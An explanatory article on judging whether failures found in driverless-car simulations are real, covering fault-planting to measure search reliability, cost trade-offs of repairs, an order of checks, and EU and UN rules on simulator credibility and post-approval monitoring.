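A guided search that finds no failures can still be strong evidence of safety, perhaps stronger than random runs, if it reliably finds failures that exist. Testers can measure this reliability by planting known faults in the software and counting how many the search finds. If it finds ten out of ten, the 95% lower confidence limit on its detection rate is 0.05^(1/10) = 74%. This estimate applies only to faults like the planted ones. Engineers tend to plant faults they can imagine, so the detection rate for unfamiliar faults may well be lower.

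### The costs of being wrong

Someone has to decide what to do about the failure that has a 14% chance of being real. Suppose a repair costs $50,000, and leaving a real fault in the cars would cause harm worth $2 million. Dismissing the failure then has an expected cost of

0.14 × $2,000,000 = $280,000

so the repair looks worthwhile even though the failure is probably spurious. On these figures, it pays whenever the chance of a real fault is above 50,000 / 2,000,000 = 2.5%.

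But a repair for a fault that exists only in the simulator can do more than waste money. Suppose the simulated brakes are too weak, and engineers respond by making the car brake earlier and harder. The real car may now stop abruptly for harmless things, and the driver behind may hit it. The EU's approval tests guard against this: the European Commission requires cars to meet a passable object, such as a manhole lid or small branch, without emergency braking above 5 m/s². If an unnecessary repair causes harm worth $200,000, repairing has an expected cost of

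$50,000 + 0.86 × $200,000 = $222,000

This is still less than the $280,000 for dismissing the failure, but the break-even probability has risen from 2.5% to 11.4%.

Checking whether the failure is real before deciding on the repair is better than either option. With a perfectly reliable check, the engineers would make the repair only 14% of the time, at an expected cost of 0.14 × $50,000 = $7,000 plus the cost of the check. Such a check is therefore worth up to $215,000. A less reliable check is worth less, but it could be much less reliable and still be worthwhile.

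The calculation also depends on who bears the harm. If a manufacturer bears only a quarter of the harm from a real fault, dismissing the failure costs it $70,000 and repairing it costs $222,000, so it has a financial reason to call the failure an artefact. The other three quarters fall on pedestrians, passengers and insurers, which is one reason to have someone outside the company review dismissed failures.

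Missed failures do not affect this decision, because nobody has seen them. In the example, the tester would have to recreate about seven reported failures to find a real one, but about 220 passes to find a missed one. Teams under pressure will spend their time on the reported failures, and the 40 unsafe scenarios among the passes will go undetected.

### An order of checks for a new counterexample

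When several checks can each eliminate spurious failures, starting with those that eliminate the most per hour saves time. Suppose one check takes 1 hour and eliminates 40% of failures, and another takes 100 hours and eliminates 60%. Running the short check first takes an average of 1 + 0.6 × 100 = 61 hours per failure, while running the long one first takes 100 + 0.4 × 1 = 100.4 hours. By this rule, reruns come first and physical tests last.

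The tester reruns the scenario in the same simulator to learn how often the failure occurs and to get a recording of it.

To find the cause of a failure, an engineer plays back the recording and starts with the oracle, the rule that flagged the failure, because it is the easiest to check. For example, the engineer checks whether the car really came within 1 m of the pedestrian while moving. The engineer then checks the pedestrian's movements, the physics and the car's own decisions, in that order. Recognising a false alarm from a collision sensor this way takes a few minutes, and could otherwise take a day on a test track.

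**Varying the inputs** needs only computing time and could come before the inspection, but the engineer chooses better variations after forming a suspicion. It helps to vary the simulator's settings as well as the scenario. If a collision disappears when the time step is halved, it is probably a numerical error. If the engineer suspects the brakes, they can make them stronger. Even when decelerating at 9 m/s², which is about the most that ordinary tyres allow on dry asphalt, a car travelling at 11.2 m/s needs 11.2² / (2 × 9) ≈ 7 m to stop. If it began braking 6 m before the pedestrian, weak simulated brakes cannot explain the collision, and the engineer should ask why the car braked so late.

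When a failure is rerun in a second simulator, that simulator should differ in the part suspected of causing the failure. If the car detected a pedestrian late, a simulator with the same laser model and a better tyre model adds little evidence about whether the failure is real.

Engineers can physically test the assumptions behind a simulated collision without recreating it. If the argument depends on the simulated brakes, they can measure the real car's stopping distance on an empty track. If it depends on detection, they can check whether a stationary car detects a moving dummy. These tests are safer than a full reconstruction, and each can confirm or refute an assumption behind many simulated failures.

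The following table applies the first four checks to the 1,140 reported failures from the earlier example. The survival rates are invented, and they assume that each check makes its mistakes independently of the others:

| After this check | Real failures kept | Spurious failures kept | Real left | Spurious left | Chance of being real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 160 | 980 | 14% |
| Rerun | 95% | 70% | 152 | 686 | 18% |
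| Inspect | 95% | 40% | 144 | 274 | 34% |
| Vary | 95% | 60% | 137 | 165 | 45% |
| Change simulator | 85% | 25% | 117 | 41 | 74% |

The tester now has 158 candidates for physical tests instead of 1,140, and about three quarters of them are real failures. But the checks have also thrown out 43 real failures, 27% of the total, although no single check threw out more than 15%. It is safer to keep the rejected failures, with the reason for each rejection, and test a few physically than to delete them. If several that were rejected for the same reason turn out to be real, the check that rejected them is too strict.

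When the possible harm is severe and immediate, precautions should come before the checks. If cars with the same software are already on the road, the manufacturer can lower their speed at crossings on the first day and then work through the checks.

### What official rules require

In the EU, simulation can support the approval of a driverless vehicle, but the European Commission also requires the national approval authority to conduct or witness physical tests. For example, a dummy pedestrian crosses the car's lane at 5 km/h, and a dummy cyclist crosses at 15 km/h.

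Before simulated results count, the manufacturer has to show that its simulation tools are credible. It documents them in a "simulation handbook", which covers these matters among others:

- **Scope:** what the manufacturer uses the simulation for, its assumptions and its known limitations.
- **Verification:** evidence that the code is correct and that errors from time steps and rounding are too small to affect the results.
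- **Sensitivity:** which settings influence the output most.
- **Validation:** comparisons with the real world on chosen measures, such as positions, detection rates or the moment of braking.
- **Uncertainty:** how far errors in the data, settings and structure of the model could change the result. Where necessary, the manufacturer adds a safety margin.

Random models must also allow exact repetition, so that a tester can reproduce a failure. The manufacturer may validate the sensors, the vehicle and the surroundings separately or together. The authority assesses the documents and may check the simulator with physical tests of its own, but the regulation does not require it to.

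The credibility rules contain no requirement to validate the simulator on failures, or to report its precision or recall. Validation scenarios must cover the conditions in which the manufacturer will use the simulator "to the maximum possible extent", which could include dangerous situations but does not single them out. The manufacturer chooses the scenarios and justifies the tolerance. Suppose it compares 990 gentle drives, in which the simulated car is 0.2 m from the real one on average, and 10 emergency stops, in which it is 3 m away. The overall average is

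(990 × 0.2 + 10 × 3) / 1,000 = 0.23 m

The average looks excellent but hides an error large enough to reverse the verdict in an emergency stop. The manufacturer has to justify the tolerance for the purpose of the test, so a careful assessor could object that an average does not suit that purpose, but the text does not rule out using one.

Two other provisions are more relevant to whether failures found in a simulator can be trusted. The manufacturer must explore the simulator's settings widely enough to find combinations that make it unstable or unrealistic. The track tests for a vehicle cutting in must include cases where a collision is unavoidable. A manufacturer could simulate those cases and compare the results, though the regulation does not require it to. The 2026 amendment on parking did not change the credibility rules.

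On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, in two versions. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members accept each other's approvals. A matching global technical regulation falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China but does not provide for mutual acceptance of approvals.

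Reports differ on when the rules take effect. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that a UN official expects them to take effect in January 2027, while Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) puts the date about one month after early July. January is more plausible for Regulation No. 185, because members of the 1958 agreement have six months to object.

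According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), these rules rely less on fixed tests and strict pass-or-fail criteria than on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring on the road and a **safety case**. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Virtual testing tools must meet "strict credibility criteria" (UN News, 2026). A late amendment, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools.

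None of these summaries mentions validation on failures. Much may depend on how authorities interpret "credibility", and the document meant to guide them was still a draft in mid-2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) covers simulation credibility, so it could suitably include a request for manufacturers to provide paired results from simulated failures and from passes near the threshold.

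The US Food and Drug Administration takes a comparable approach to computer models in medical device applications. Its 2023 guidance ties the amount of evidence to how much the decision depends on the model and how much harm a wrong decision could do. The agency also asks applicants to justify the relevance of their validation tests to the model's intended use. This principle is general, but it applies to failures too. If a company uses a model to predict when an implant will break, comparisons with implants that never came close to breaking have little relevance.

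After approval, the EU rules add a check that no simulator can provide. The manufacturer must report serious collisions without delay and show every year that the cars' record is consistent with the safety performance assessed before they went on sale. This can expose failures missed before approval, but only after they happen on the road, and only if they are fairly common. For most kinds of driverless vehicle, the EU limits each type to 1,500 registrations a year. If 1,500 vehicles each drive 50,000 km a year, they cover 75 million km. A fault that causes a collision every 10 million km would appear seven or eight times in the first year. One that causes a death every billion kilometres would take an average of 13 years to appear once.
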